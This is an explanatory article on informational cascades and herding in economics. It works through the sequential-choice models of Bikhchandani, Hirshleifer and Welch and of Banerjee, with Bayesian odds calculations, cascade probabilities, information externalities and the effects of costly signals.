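# Informational Cascades: Rational Imitation, Herding and Market Bubbles

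## Why people copy each other, and the ideas the model needs

An informational cascade occurs when a person's best choice is the same whatever private evidence they hold, because other people's earlier choices outweigh it. Economists worked out the idea at the end of the 1980s to explain how people who reason correctly, and have no particular wish to resemble their neighbours, could still copy one another, even when most of them have grounds for choosing something else.

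The usual everyday example is the choice between two unfamiliar restaurants, which Banerjee (1992) credits to an anonymous referee in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. A hundred people arrive one after another at restaurants A and B, which are next door to each other. They all start out believing that A is very slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51 per cent to 49. Each person also has one private hint about which is better. Any hint may be wrong, and all are equally reliable. Suppose 99 of the hints favour B, but the first person to arrive has the one that favours A. She goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's hint, which cancels her own hint in favour of B. That leaves only the initial belief that A is slightly more likely to be better, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces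 the same problem she did. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that, and all hundred eat at A, although anyone who could pool the hints would be almost certain that B was better.

Each diner in this story draws the correct inference from what she can see and then does what is best for herself. That is all economists mean here by calling the imitation rational.

The larger puzzle comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), the starting point for most later work. People within a group often behave alike, while a neighbouring group behaves differently. Teenagers at one school take drugs, for example, and teenagers at another refuse them. The common choice may well be a poor one, and it can change surprisingly fast. Unmarried couples who lived together caused scandal in the 1950s, but by the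 1980s hardly anyone noticed them. The rejection of communism began in Poland and then spread rapidly through Eastern Europe. Many theories explain the uniformity, but it is difficult to explain the mistakes and sudden reversals with the same theory.

### Four older explanations

The 1992 paper lists four mechanisms that other scholars had proposed. One is punishment, in which a group imposes sanctions on those who deviate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes, norms backed by sanctions can rescue people from situations in which each pursues their own interest and all end up worse off. Sanctions can also prop up a dictatorship that nearly everyone would prefer to be rid of, so this mechanism can explain bad outcomes as well as good ones. But it needs somebody to do the punishing, so it can't explain why diners copy each other's choice of restaurant when nobody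 would punish them for choosing the emptier one.

People may also act alike because an action benefits each of them more when others take it too. Economists call this a positive payoff externality. For example, once a few people drive on the right, everyone else has an excellent reason to do the same. This effect can also push a better technology off the market, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the Beta video system as an example. Or people may simply like to conform, and then a group can settle on something fairly arbitrary, such as bell-bottom jeans.

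These three mechanisms don't easily explain why customs change. Under each of them, every person who follows a custom makes following it more attractive to the next, so a custom with a million followers should be much harder to dislodge than one with ten.

Communication, the fourth mechanism, has the opposite weakness, because it does not explain the errors if talk is free and believable. Early adopters can then tell later ones what is good or bad about an option, so the group pools what its members know and converges on the right answer. Real talk is neither free nor always believable, so this objection applies only to an idealised version of the mechanism. The cascade model goes to the other extreme and assumes that people see what others did without learning why. One defence offered for this assumption is that actions may be more credible than words.

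The rival theories can explain sudden change under certain conditions. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede in a footnote to their 1992 paper that, in the economist Timur Kuran's work on sanctions, small shifts can overturn behaviour when conditions happen to be right. Expectations can have the same effect. If everyone believes that the government is about to fall, speaking out becomes safer, and more people do it. Those theories require either that a society is already near a tipping point or that some event changes everyone's expectations together. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a stronger claim for cascades, that groups will systematically end up near the borderline between two choices because they settle on one after learning very little. They do not offer cascades as a replacement for the other four mechanisms, and they write that most actual cases are mixtures.

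### Where the model came from

Several people arrived at the idea at nearly the same time. In September 1989, Ivo Welch had a draft, "Sequential Sales, Path Dependence, and Cascades", about companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Late investors can see how earlier ones responded and may imitate them. The finished article, "Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades", appeared in June 1992. Abhijit Banerjee, working independently, also had a version in 1989, with fuller proofs than the one he published in August 1992. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Welch, all then at the University of California, Los Angeles, published their joint paper that October. It included parts of Welch's draft and extended the argument from shares to almost any choice people make in sequence.

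What Banerjee called herd behaviour is essentially what the other three called an informational cascade. Their term is less ambiguous, because "herding" has several other meanings in economics. Banerjee concentrated on how a person who joins the crowd harms everyone who chooses after her, since they might have learned something if she had acted on her own evidence. He also separated his account from theories in which managers copy each other to protect their reputations. In his model, people keep the full return from their choices and have no reputation to protect. The joint paper gave more attention to how easily a settled pattern breaks. The three economists who wrote it later joined Omer Tamuz of Caltech to survey three decades of this research. Their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), came out in the *Journal of Economic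 Literature* in 2024, and much of the vocabulary below comes from it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say exactly when copying is sensible, one needs a rule for combining pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. If something has a probability of 0.7, the odds in its favour are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7:3. To go back from odds of a:b to a probability, divide a by a + b. The rule is then a single multiplication:

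odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

In the simplest model in the 1992 paper, each person decides whether to adopt an option that is worth either 1 or 0, with both values equally likely at the outset. Adopting costs one half, and the value and cost are the same for everyone. A person who adopts therefore gains a half if the option is worth 1 and loses a half if it is worth 0, while a person who rejects it gets nothing. The option's expected value equals the probability that it is worth 1, so a person does best to adopt when that probability is above one half and to reject when it is below.

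Each person also receives a private signal, which is evidence that only they can see. The signal is either good or bad, and it points to the right choice with probability p, called the signal precision. Let p be 0.7. A good signal then appears 70 per cent of the time if the option is worth 1 and 30 per cent if it is worth 0, so it multiplies the odds that the option is worth 1 by 7/3. A bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, the calculation is as follows.

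| Signals taken into account | Odds that the option is worth 1 | Probability | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 0.5 | Either |
| One good | 7:3 | 0.7 | Adopt |
| One good, one bad | 1:1 | 0.5 | Either |
| Two good | 49:9 | about 0.845 | Adopt |
| Two good, one bad | 7:3 | 0.7 | Adopt |
| Three good | 343:27 | about 0.927 | Adopt |

A good and a bad signal cancel exactly, so only the difference between the numbers of good and bad signals matters. The second diner's hint, for example, cancelled the first diner's and put her back at 51:49. Each further signal in the same direction changes the probability less than the one before: the first good signal raises it by 0.2, the second by about 0.145 and the third by about 0.08.

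Multiplying in this way is valid only if the signals are independent given the true value, meaning that one person getting a misleading signal does not make the next person more likely to get one. Two diners who have read the same newspaper review have one signal between them, and anyone who counted it twice would be overconfident.

When the probability is exactly one half, a person has no reason to prefer either choice, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. In the 1992 example, an indifferent person flips a coin. In the later survey, they follow their private signal, which simplifies the calculations because the first two people's choices then always reveal their signals.

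### Cascades and herds

People in the queue see one another's actions but not their signals, so they have to infer the signals from the actions. The social belief is the probability that an outsider who saw only those actions would assign to the option being worth 1. If the first person adopts, the outsider can infer a good signal, and the social belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the second person also adopts, it rises to about 0.845, assuming that indifferent people follow their own signals.

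If the third person has a bad signal, the odds fall from the 49:9 implied by the two earlier adoptions to 7:3, so adopting is still the better bet. She would also adopt with a good signal. An informational cascade occurs when a person's action is the same whatever her signal, and this one is an adopt cascade. In a reject cascade, everyone turns the option down whatever their signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have already refused a paper. The referee has some reason to refuse it too, even if it reads well. Acceptance cascades cannot arise in this setting, because the first journal to accept a paper ends the process.

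A herd is a run of people who all take the same action from some point on, for whatever reason. Observers can recognise a herd from the record of what people did, but to establish a cascade they have to know what those people would have done with different evidence.

Herds can form without cascades. Suppose a restaurant is so busy that the social belief in its favour is 0.99, or odds of 99:1. Most passers-by have only ordinary signals, but occasionally one has seen the kitchen and has evidence of 1,000 to 1 against the restaurant. That person would put the chance that it is good at about 9 per cent and walk on. Until such a person arrives, everybody goes in and forms a herd. Yet no one is in a cascade, because any of them would have stayed out if they had seen the kitchen. Each new customer also adds a little information, because her going in shows that she has not seen anything terrible.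 If signals can be no stronger than 1,000 to 1, the social belief would eventually outweigh this evidence and a cascade would begin. Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that when there is no limit to how convincing a signal can be, a herd is certain to form even though a cascade never does.

A cascade can also last for only one person. Suppose the third person in the queue adopts whatever her signal, as before, and the fourth is an expert whose signal has a precision of 0.95. A bad signal from this expert multiplies the odds by 1/19, taking them from 49:9 to 49:171, a probability of about 0.22, so the expert rejects. If the people further back know how precise the expert's signal is, a fifth person with an ordinary good signal arrives at a probability of only 0.40 and rejects too. She would also reject with a bad signal, so a reject cascade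 has replaced the adopt cascade within two places in the queue.

Herding also has another common meaning. For Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), writing about financial markets, an investor herds when knowing what others have done changes her decision. The third person in the queue is in a cascade whatever her signal, but by this definition she herds only if her signal is bad, because on her own she would have rejected. With a good signal, she would have adopted anyway.

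A long row of identical choices could come from a cascade, from a herd of people who are all still using their own signals, or from any of the four older mechanisms, so choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, dealt with part of the problem by eliciting their subjects' beliefs as well as observing their choices. A researcher who has only sales figures or voting records cannot do this.

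## How a cascade starts

A cascade can begin with the third person in the queue, and in the binary example from 1992 it usually does. Everyone chooses once, in an order they can't change, and sees all the earlier choices. Everyone knows how the others reason, so each person can infer the signal behind a choice. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call the first four people Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. The values, costs and signals are the same as before, with p at 0.7. For now, an indifferent person flips a fair coin, as in the 1992 paper.

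### From Ann to Dan

Ann has only her signal to go on, so she adopts if it is good and rejects if it is bad. Everyone after her can therefore infer her signal from her choice.

Suppose Ann adopts. If Bob's signal is good, he adopts too. If it is bad, it cancels Ann's and he flips a coin. Bob therefore rejects only if his signal is bad, but he may adopt with either signal. He adopts with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the option is worth 1, and with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is worth 0. His adoption multiplies the odds that the option is worth 1 by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3, whereas a good signal that everyone could see would multiply them by about 2.3.

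If Carol sees two adoptions, she starts from a social belief of 0.753 (odds of 119:39). A bad signal of her own lowers that to 0.567, which is still above one half, so she adopts. Her bad signal exactly cancels Ann's good one, leaving only Bob's adoption, which is weak evidence in favor of adopting. Lecture notes from Ohio State University on the 1992 paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give Carol's belief in this position for any signal precision p as (p + 1)/3, which is above one half whenever p is. Carol therefore adopts at any such precision, as long as her signal is no more precise than the others'.

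If Ann and Bob both reject, Carol is in a reject cascade by the same reasoning. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their signals must have been opposite. Carol is then back at even odds and follows her own signal, just as Ann did.

Dan, who is fourth, sees three adoptions. Carol would have adopted with either signal, so the chance of seeing her adopt was 1 whatever the option was worth, and her choice leaves the odds unchanged. Dan therefore starts from the same 0.753 as Carol did, and since his signal has the same precision, he too adopts whichever signal he gets. His choice is equally uninformative, so the fifth person is in the same position, as is everyone after. The five-hundredth person sees 499 adoptions and learns only as much from them as Carol learned from two. Since nobody from Carol onward adds evidence, only something from outside the example can end the cascade, such as fresh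 public news or a person with a better signal.

People who reason correctly never reject once a cascade of adoption has started, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what later people should infer if someone does. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that later people treat the deviator as if she had adopted. They argue that this assumption loses no generality, because nobody's payoff depends on what later people do, so nobody has a reason to deviate in order to influence them. Real observers, however, might well suspect that the deviator knew something they didn't.

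In Bikhchandani and colleagues' decision rule, the past matters only through the lead, which is the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections.

| Lead of adoptions | With a good signal | With a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1 | Adopt | Flip a coin |
| 0 | Adopt | Reject |
| −1 | Flip a coin | Reject |
| −2 or less | Reject | Reject |

People would therefore do as well with a running tally of sales and refusals as with the full history. The Ohio State notes compare the process to deuce in tennis, where the game goes on until one player is two points ahead. The process can return to a tie any number of times, but it eventually ends with probability 1.

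### How long it takes

For no cascade to have begun after two people, Ann and Bob must have had different signals, and Bob's coin must have come down on the side of his own. The first of these has probability 2p(1 − p) and the second one half, so together they give p(1 − p), or p − p². With p = 0.7 that is 0.21. If it happens, Carol and Dan start again from even odds with the same chance of ending level, and so does every later pair. Hence, for an even number of people n:

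probability that no cascade has begun after n people = (p − p²)^(n/2)

For p = 0.7, the probability that no cascade has started is 0.21 after two people and about 0.044 after four. There is no separate formula for odd numbers of people because the lead can only reach two after an even number of choices. To someone who does not know what the option is worth, the two kinds of cascade are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.395 after two people.

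The formula also shows that better signals start cascades sooner. With p = 0.9, the chance of no cascade after two people is only 0.09, and with p barely above one half it is nearly 0.25. Accurate signals tend to agree, and agreement starts a cascade. But even when each signal is only slightly better than chance, the probability that ten people choose without starting a cascade is below 0.1 per cent.

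### What an indifferent person does

Under the rule in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Bob follows his own signal instead of flipping the coin, so Carol learns as much from his adoption as from Ann's. If her own signal is bad, she then joins the cascade with a belief of 0.7, as in the earlier calculation, rather than 0.567.

Cascades also start later under this rule. The first two people don't start one if their signals differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 in the running example. Each later pair of signals has the same chance of differing, so the probability of no cascade after n people is (2p(1 − p))^(n/2).

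| People who have chosen | No cascade yet, coin flip | No cascade yet, own signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

On average, about 2.5 people choose before a cascade begins under the coin-flip rule, and about 3.4 under the other rule. Cascades start sooner with the coin because it sometimes leads Bob to choose the same as Ann when his signal points against her choice, and Carol cannot tell whether his choice came from his signal or the coin.

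The choice of rule has caused some argument. Koessler and Ziegelmeyer (2000), in *Tie-breaking Rules and Informational Cascades*, argue that the binary result "heavily depends" on the convention and that relaxing it allows equilibria in which cascades need not appear. Suppose, for example, that Carol believes indifferent people always copy. She would then expect Bob to adopt with either signal, so she learns nothing from his adoption. If her own signal is bad, it cancels Ann's, so she is indifferent too and could adopt or reject.

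Bikhchandani and colleagues answer in their survey that slight changes to the parameters remove the ties and leave similar results. For example, if each person's signal is slightly more precise than the previous person's, Bob strictly prefers his own signal to Ann's, and Carol still follows two adoptions whatever her own signal. If people start out very slightly in favour of adopting, Bob strictly prefers to follow Ann's adoption, and the cascade starts with him. Cascades therefore do not need ties, though ties affect when a cascade begins and perhaps which way it goes. The objection is stronger against experiments that reproduce the exactly even odds. Neither option is a mistake for a subject in Bob's position who holds a bad signal, and what the next subject should infer from his choice depends on what she believes indifferent people do.

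Some people favour their own signal even when they are not indifferent. Acharya, Park and Zaidman (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation*, model a person who would like her signal to be right. Her belief that it is right is a weighted average of 1, with weight w, and the correct Bayesian probability, with weight 1 − w. With p = 0.7 and a lead of two against her, the correct probability is 0.3. If w = 0.3, her belief is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so she follows her signal. With a lead of three, her belief falls to about 0.41, and she joins the others. The cascade therefore starts later than it would among unbiased people. If w is one half or more, everyone always follows their own signal and no cascade starts.

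### The order of the signals

Suppose the first four signals are good, good, bad, bad. Ann and Bob adopt, Carol and Dan follow them despite their own bad signals, and everyone after them adopts too. If the same four signals arrive in the order bad, bad, good, good, everyone rejects, including Carol and Dan, who now hold the good signals. Economists call such an outcome path-dependent because it depends on the order of the signals as well as their content.

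Two good and two bad signals can arrive in six orders. If indifferent people follow their own signals, one order produces an adopt cascade and one a reject cascade. The other four leave the fifth person at even odds, as the pooled evidence would in all six. If indifferent people flip a coin instead, the outcome also depends on luck. When Ann has a good signal and Bob a bad one, an adopt cascade begins if Bob's coin lands on adopt. If it lands on reject, Carol decides as if she were first.

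None of this would happen if people could see one another's signals. After two good and two bad signals, in any order, the fifth person would go by her own. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this case with one in which only actions are visible. For any given sequence of signals, people behave identically in both cases until a cascade begins. After that, if only actions are visible, behaviour never changes. If signals are visible, later people see Carol's bad signal even though she adopts, and a long enough run of bad signals will eventually lead people to reject.

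Once a cascade begins, people learn much less from seeing others' actions than they would from seeing their signals. Suppose the option is worth 1 and a hundred people have chosen. If their signals were visible, the next person would typically see about 70 good and 30 bad ones. That surplus of 40 good signals would put the odds that the option is worth 1 at (7/3)^40, or roughly 500 trillion to 1. If only their actions were visible and an adopt cascade had begun, the odds would be 49:9, a little better than 5 to 1, and would remain the same even after a million people had chosen.

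People come to behave alike in both situations, but when signals are visible, the common choice is almost certain to be right in the long run.

### The general result

Bikhchandani and colleagues also give a general model that isn't limited to two signals and two possible values. The option can have any finite number of possible values, some above its cost and some below, and each person draws one of a finite number of signals. Given the true value, the draws are independent and everyone has the same chance of drawing each signal. Every signal is possible at every value. They then add two conditions.

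The first condition is that the signals can be ordered so that a higher signal is better news. For any two neighbouring signals, the probability of the lower one divided by the probability of the higher one must never increase as the option's value increases, and for at least one pair it must fall. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. The second condition is that none of the possible values exactly equals the cost. According to Proposition 1 of the 1992 paper, under these conditions the probability that a cascade starts approaches one as the number of people increases.

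The proof starts with a queue in which no cascade has begun and shows that one must eventually begin. The numbers here come from an example in the paper's appendix, where it is used for another purpose. Signals are low, middling or high. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 if the option is worth 1, and 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05 if it is worth 0.

Outside a cascade, a person's choice depends on her signal. Since the signals are ordered, she must be using a cutoff, adopting either on a middling or high signal or only on a high one. Later people can work out which cutoff she used, because it depends only on the choices before hers. With the lower cutoff, she adopts 80 per cent of the time if the option is worth 1 and 60 per cent of the time if it is worth 0. With the higher cutoff, she adopts 10 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively.

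Suppose 2,000 people have chosen and there is still no cascade. At least 1,000 of them must have used the same cutoff. If they used the lower one, about 800 of those 1,000 will have adopted when the option is worth 1, and about 600 when it is worth 0. By the law of large numbers, the next person is extremely unlikely to confuse the two cases, so she is almost certain what the option is worth. Her own signal can at most double or halve the odds, which is far too little to change her choice, so she ignores it and a cascade begins.

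This reasoning only sets an upper limit on how long a queue can go without a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a cascade often starts much earlier, on little evidence, and is often wrong.

The proof assumes that the list of signals is finite and that no signal rules out any value. These assumptions limit how far one person's signal can move the odds, and the evidence from earlier choices can exceed that limit. Richer kinds of signals can remove the limit. The ordering of the signals ensures that people adopt at different rates when the option has different values. Without it, two values might produce the same adoption rate, and observers could not distinguish them however many choices they saw. A cascade is permanent once it starts because everyone draws from the same set of signals, so nobody later in line can receive a stronger signal than those available to the first person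 who ignored their own.

The ban on values equal to the cost rules out cases in which a cascade might never start. For example, an option might cost one half and have a possible value of 0, one half or 1. If its true value is one half, people become more and more confident of that as evidence accumulates. A good signal then moves the expected value just above the cost and a bad one moves it just below, so people may go on following their own signals forever. The condition is mild because values and costs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be equal.

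For the ties that Bob and others face, the general model uses yet another convention, under which an indifferent person adopts. Bikhchandani and colleagues chose it to simplify the notation. In the binary example, this convention would favour adoption, because Bob would follow Ann whenever she adopted, so half of all queues would enter an adopt cascade starting with him.

### Banerjee's model

In all these examples people have only two actions to choose from, but Banerjee showed in 1992 that people can herd even with a continuous range of options. One might expect such a range to prevent herding, because each person could move her choice slightly towards her own signal, and those after her could infer that signal from her choice.

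In Banerjee's model, each person picks a point on a line from 0 to 1. One point is right, and all are equally likely to be the right one. Only people who pick exactly that point receive a reward. Each person has a probability α of receiving a signal. The signal names the right point with probability β and a random point otherwise, and the person cannot tell whether it is right. People choose in turn and see the earlier choices, but they do not know whether those who made them had signals.

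People copy exactly because the reward is all-or-nothing. If Ann picked 0.62 because of a signal, there is a real chance that 0.62 is right. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey, picking a point even slightly different from hers would lose that chance. A compromise between her point and one's own is worthless too. Compromise would make sense if the reward shrank gradually with distance from the right point. Banerjee gives the example of people who try to guess an unknown average and whose loss is the square of their error. Each person's guess then reflects everything she knows, so later people can recover her signal from it, and the guesses converge on the truth.

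With the all-or-nothing reward, Banerjee needs three conventions about ties. People with no signal choose 0 if everyone before them has done so, so a choice of 0 indicates that the person had no signal. Someone indifferent between her own signal and another person's choice follows her signal. Someone indifferent between several earlier choices takes the highest-numbered one.

Ann follows her signal if she has one and picks 0 if she does not. Suppose she picks 0.62, so that everyone knows she had a signal. If Bob has no signal, he copies her. If he has a different one, it is exactly as likely to be right as hers, and by convention he follows it. Now suppose that both have picked 0.62 and that Carol has a signal for 0.35. Her signal is as good as Ann's, so Carol's decision depends on Bob's choice. Bob may have had no signal and simply copied Ann. But he may have had his own signal for 0.62,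 which would prove the point right, since two false signals never name the same point. His agreement is therefore more likely if 0.62 is right than if 0.35 is, by a factor of 1 + αβ/(1 − α). If α and β are both one half, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of 0.62. Carol therefore gives up her signal and picks 0.62, and so does everyone after her, whatever their own signals.

A herd can also form after a run of disagreement. As long as each newcomer has a different signal, she follows it, and the choices spread out along the line. Then someone arrives without a signal and copies the highest-numbered choice so far. Two people have now made the same choice, although the second had no evidence for it, and the next person joins them for the same reason that Carol followed Bob.

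Such a crowd can still break up if an earlier person picked the right point. Sooner or later somebody will receive a signal for that point and recognise from the match that it must be right, and everyone behind her will follow. But if nobody found the right point before an uninformed person first copied someone, nobody ever will. The probability of this is (1 − α)(1 − β)/(1 − α(1 − β)) however many people there are, which is one third when α and β are both one half. If people chose without watching each other, a large enough population would almost certainly include someone who got it right.

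Banerjee chose his three tie-breaking conventions to minimize herding. The conventions affect whether herds last more than how often they form. Morone (2008) found that using different conventions did not dramatically change the overall probability of herding. In the published version of the analysis, Morone (2012) changed one of the three and found that people could then abandon an incorrect herd but not a correct one.

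Rewarding originality does not always prevent herding. Banerjee also considered a larger prize for the first person to find the right point, as in academic research. A person with her own signal then has more reason to trust it and may resist a small crowd. But people without signals still copy others, and the crowd can grow until joining it is more attractive than trying for the prize. If the first prize is only slightly larger than the others, two people at one point are still enough for the third to join them.

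## What imitation gains the individual and costs the group

Nothing in the binary example can correct a cascade once it has started, so if it starts on the wrong option, nearly everyone ends up wrong. This happens about one time in four when signals are right 70 per cent of the time and people break ties with a coin flip.

### How often a cascade is wrong

Suppose the option is worth 1, so that adopting is right, and let indifferent people follow their own signals. Ann and Bob start a correct cascade if both have good signals, which has probability p², and a wrong one if both have bad signals, which has probability (1 − p)². If their signals differ, Carol and Dan start again from even odds with the same chances. The long-run result therefore depends only on how these two probabilities compare:

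probability of a correct cascade = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) derives an equivalent formula by treating the lead as a random walk that starts at 0, moves up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, and stops at +2 or −2.

With a coin flip, Ann and Bob can also start a cascade when their signals differ. Half the time Bob's coin makes him copy Ann, and she is as likely to be the one with the bad signal as the one with the good. This adds p(1 − p)/2 to the chance of a correct cascade and the same amount to the chance of a wrong one. The two totals are then p(p + 1)/2 and (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, which together make 1 − p + p², so:

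probability of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

| Signal precision (p) | Right when deciding alone | Correct cascade, coin flip | Correct cascade, own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94.0% | 98.8% |

If each person's private signal is right 60 per cent of the time and people flip a coin when they are indifferent, about 37 per cent of cascades settle on the wrong choice. The share is still 6 per cent when signals are right 90 per cent of the time.

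The higher figures in the last column depend on good and bad signals being exactly equal in strength. In *Observational Learning with a Budget*, Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) let the signal's reliability differ according to whether the option is good or bad. If both reliabilities are 0.7, a correct cascade has probability 0.84. If one moves slightly away from 0.7, the probability drops to about 0.75, the coin-flip value, because opposite signals no longer cancel. If good signals are slightly stronger than bad ones, Bob follows Ann's adoption even when his own signal is bad. One adoption is then enough to start a cascade, although a reject cascade still takes two rejections. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone with a small budget for improving people's signals may do better to keep the two reliabilities equal than to spend the whole budget.

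### Deciding alone, late in the queue, or together

At p = 0.6, a person who decides alone is right 60 per cent of the time. Bob does no better under the coin-flip rule. If his signal agrees with Ann's, he does what he would have done anyway, and if it disagrees, both choices are equally likely to be right. Carol is right 62.4 per cent of the time. People much further back are right 63.2 per cent of the time, so Carol already gets most of the benefit anyone can get from watching the others.

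Someone who could collect 101 private signals and follow the majority would choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time. If adopting brings a gain or loss of one half, the average payoff is 0.05 for a person deciding alone, about 0.066 for a person late in the queue and about 0.24 for someone who follows the majority of 101 signals.

Imitation is therefore rational in the sense that nobody in the queue could expect to do better by following her own signal, given what she can see. On average, late arrivals do a little better than they would alone. But imitation combines people's knowledge poorly, because the group holds enough evidence to be right almost every time and uses only a few people's signals. When signals are very weak, the individual's gain almost disappears too. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in their survey that if p is one half plus a tiny amount ε, a cascade under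 the own-signal rule is right with a probability of about one half plus 2ε.

Imitation also makes people's mistakes more likely to coincide. If 101 people decide alone at p = 0.6, about 40 of them will choose wrongly, but the majority has a 98 per cent chance of being right. In a cascade each person is slightly more likely to be right, but nearly all of them are right or wrong together, and the majority's chance of being right falls to about 63 per cent. In *Logical Models of Informational Cascades*, Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013) note more generally that if people guessed in secret and someone counted the votes at the end, the majority's probability of being right would approach 1 as the group grew. They add that this is no longer guaranteed when people hear one another's guesses.

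### The information externality

When Carol joins a cascade, Dan loses the chance to learn her signal. She has no reason to take this into account, because her payoff depends only on whether her own choice is right. Economists call such an effect on later people an information externality.

A few extra mistakes by early choosers can prevent many more by those who follow. Among a thousand people with p = 0.6, an average of about 630 choose correctly under the coin-flip rule. If the first 101 instead followed their own signals regardless of what they saw, and everyone else followed the majority of those 101, about 940 would be right on average. The first 101 would together make about three more mistakes than under the coin-flip rule, and the rest would make over 300 fewer. But any one of the 101 would do better by copying, so the arrangement would not last without another incentive.

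Cascades can still form when people care about future payoffs as well as immediate ones, according to *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (2019). Some strategies available to such people are more cooperative and reveal more of what they know. But as long as they discount the future at a fixed rate, the probability of a cascade still approaches 1 as the number of people grows, and the cascade tends to start relatively early.

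A government might try to help by controlling what people see. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study a planner who observes every past choice, but not the signals behind them, and decides how much to tell each newcomer. In their model, signals can be arbitrarily strong, so a wrong herd always breaks eventually. But if very strong signals are rare enough, the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. For a broad class of such signals, Brandl and colleagues prove that no disclosure policy can make that number finite. Precise information about earlier choices helps the newcomer avoid mistakes, but it also leads her to ignore her own signal, so the planner learns little from what she does. With vaguer information, she relies more on her own signal, so her choice reveals more but is wrong more often.

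A planner who could dictate how people used their signals would succeed, so the obstacle is how people choose to use their information. Subsidies for the unpopular choice can change that, but the planner must be able to raise them without limit as confidence in the popular choice grows. Few people will collect them. Brandl and colleagues show that the planner's actual spending can be arbitrarily small, although no finite budget could guarantee the offers.

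### When people have to pay for their signals

So far everyone has received a signal without spending money or effort. If getting a signal takes either, there is a second externality, because a person deciding whether to investigate ignores what others could learn from the result.

Let p be 0.7. Without a signal, Ann gains nothing on average from either choice. With one, she adopts half the time and is right in 70 per cent of those cases, for an average gain of 0.1. She therefore buys the signal if it costs less than 0.1.

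If Ann adopts, Bob can copy her without buying a signal and expect to gain 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If he buys a signal and it is good (probability 0.58), his belief rises to 0.845 and he expects to gain 0.345 from adopting. If it is bad, his belief falls back to 0.5 and he expects to gain nothing. His average gain before paying for the signal is 0.58 × 0.345, which is also 0.2. The signal is worth nothing to him because even a bad one would only make him indifferent, so he won't buy it at any price above zero. Carol knows that Bob bought nothing, so she is in the same position and makes the same decision, as does everyone after her. The same holds if Ann rejects.

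The whole population then depends on Ann's one signal and is right 70 per cent of the time, less often than in either kind of cascade with free signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people are still better off than if each had investigated alone. Bob is as accurate as he would have been with his own signal, and he hasn't had to pay for one.

Imitation can even make people less accurate than they would be on their own. In the survey's example, everyone sees the same slightly unreliable record of earlier choices. Suppose the record of Ann's choice is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Anyone who follows it is right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for someone who buys a signal. Buying would raise Bob's average payoff by only 0.01, so if the signal costs 0.03, it is worth buying for Ann but not for Bob or anyone after him. Everyone from Bob onwards therefore makes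 worse choices than an isolated person would, but is still better off than if they had paid for the signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues connect this result with what psychologists call groupthink, in which discussion seems to make a group's decisions worse.

Some economists have asked whether rewards could get people investigating again. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025) finds that a reward for going against earlier choices can lead people to resume buying signals. But if the reward is too large, people go against both the crowd and their own beliefs without buying more information.

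Rewarding proof can also lead people to the wrong action. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, let people who already have a private signal pay for a public test. A success proves that the state is one and earns the investigator a bounty, but the test can also fail when the state is one. In one version of their model, testing eliminates wrong cascades when the state is zero but makes them more likely when it is one. A person with a favourable signal may test instead of starting a correct cascade, and if the test fails, people after her may abandon the right action. A larger bounty can make both proof and this mistake more likely.

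### Fashion leaders

In the binary model, when people differ in how much they know, having the most knowledgeable go first is often the worst order for those who follow.

Suppose Ann chooses first and her signal is right 71 per cent of the time, while everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time. If Bob, who chooses second, has a signal that disagrees with her choice, he copies her anyway because her signal is more reliable. Everyone after him does the same, so they are all right 71 per cent of the time.

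If Ann's precision falls to 0.69, Bob follows his own signal whenever it disagrees with her choice, so his choice always reveals his signal. Carol therefore has two people's evidence as well as her own. Bob is right 70 per cent of the time, slightly less than before, but Carol is right about 78 per cent of the time and people far down the queue about 80 per cent. Making Ann slightly less well informed has raised the accuracy of everyone from Carol onwards by at least seven percentage points. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved the general result in 1992, and they call people in Ann's position fashion leaders.

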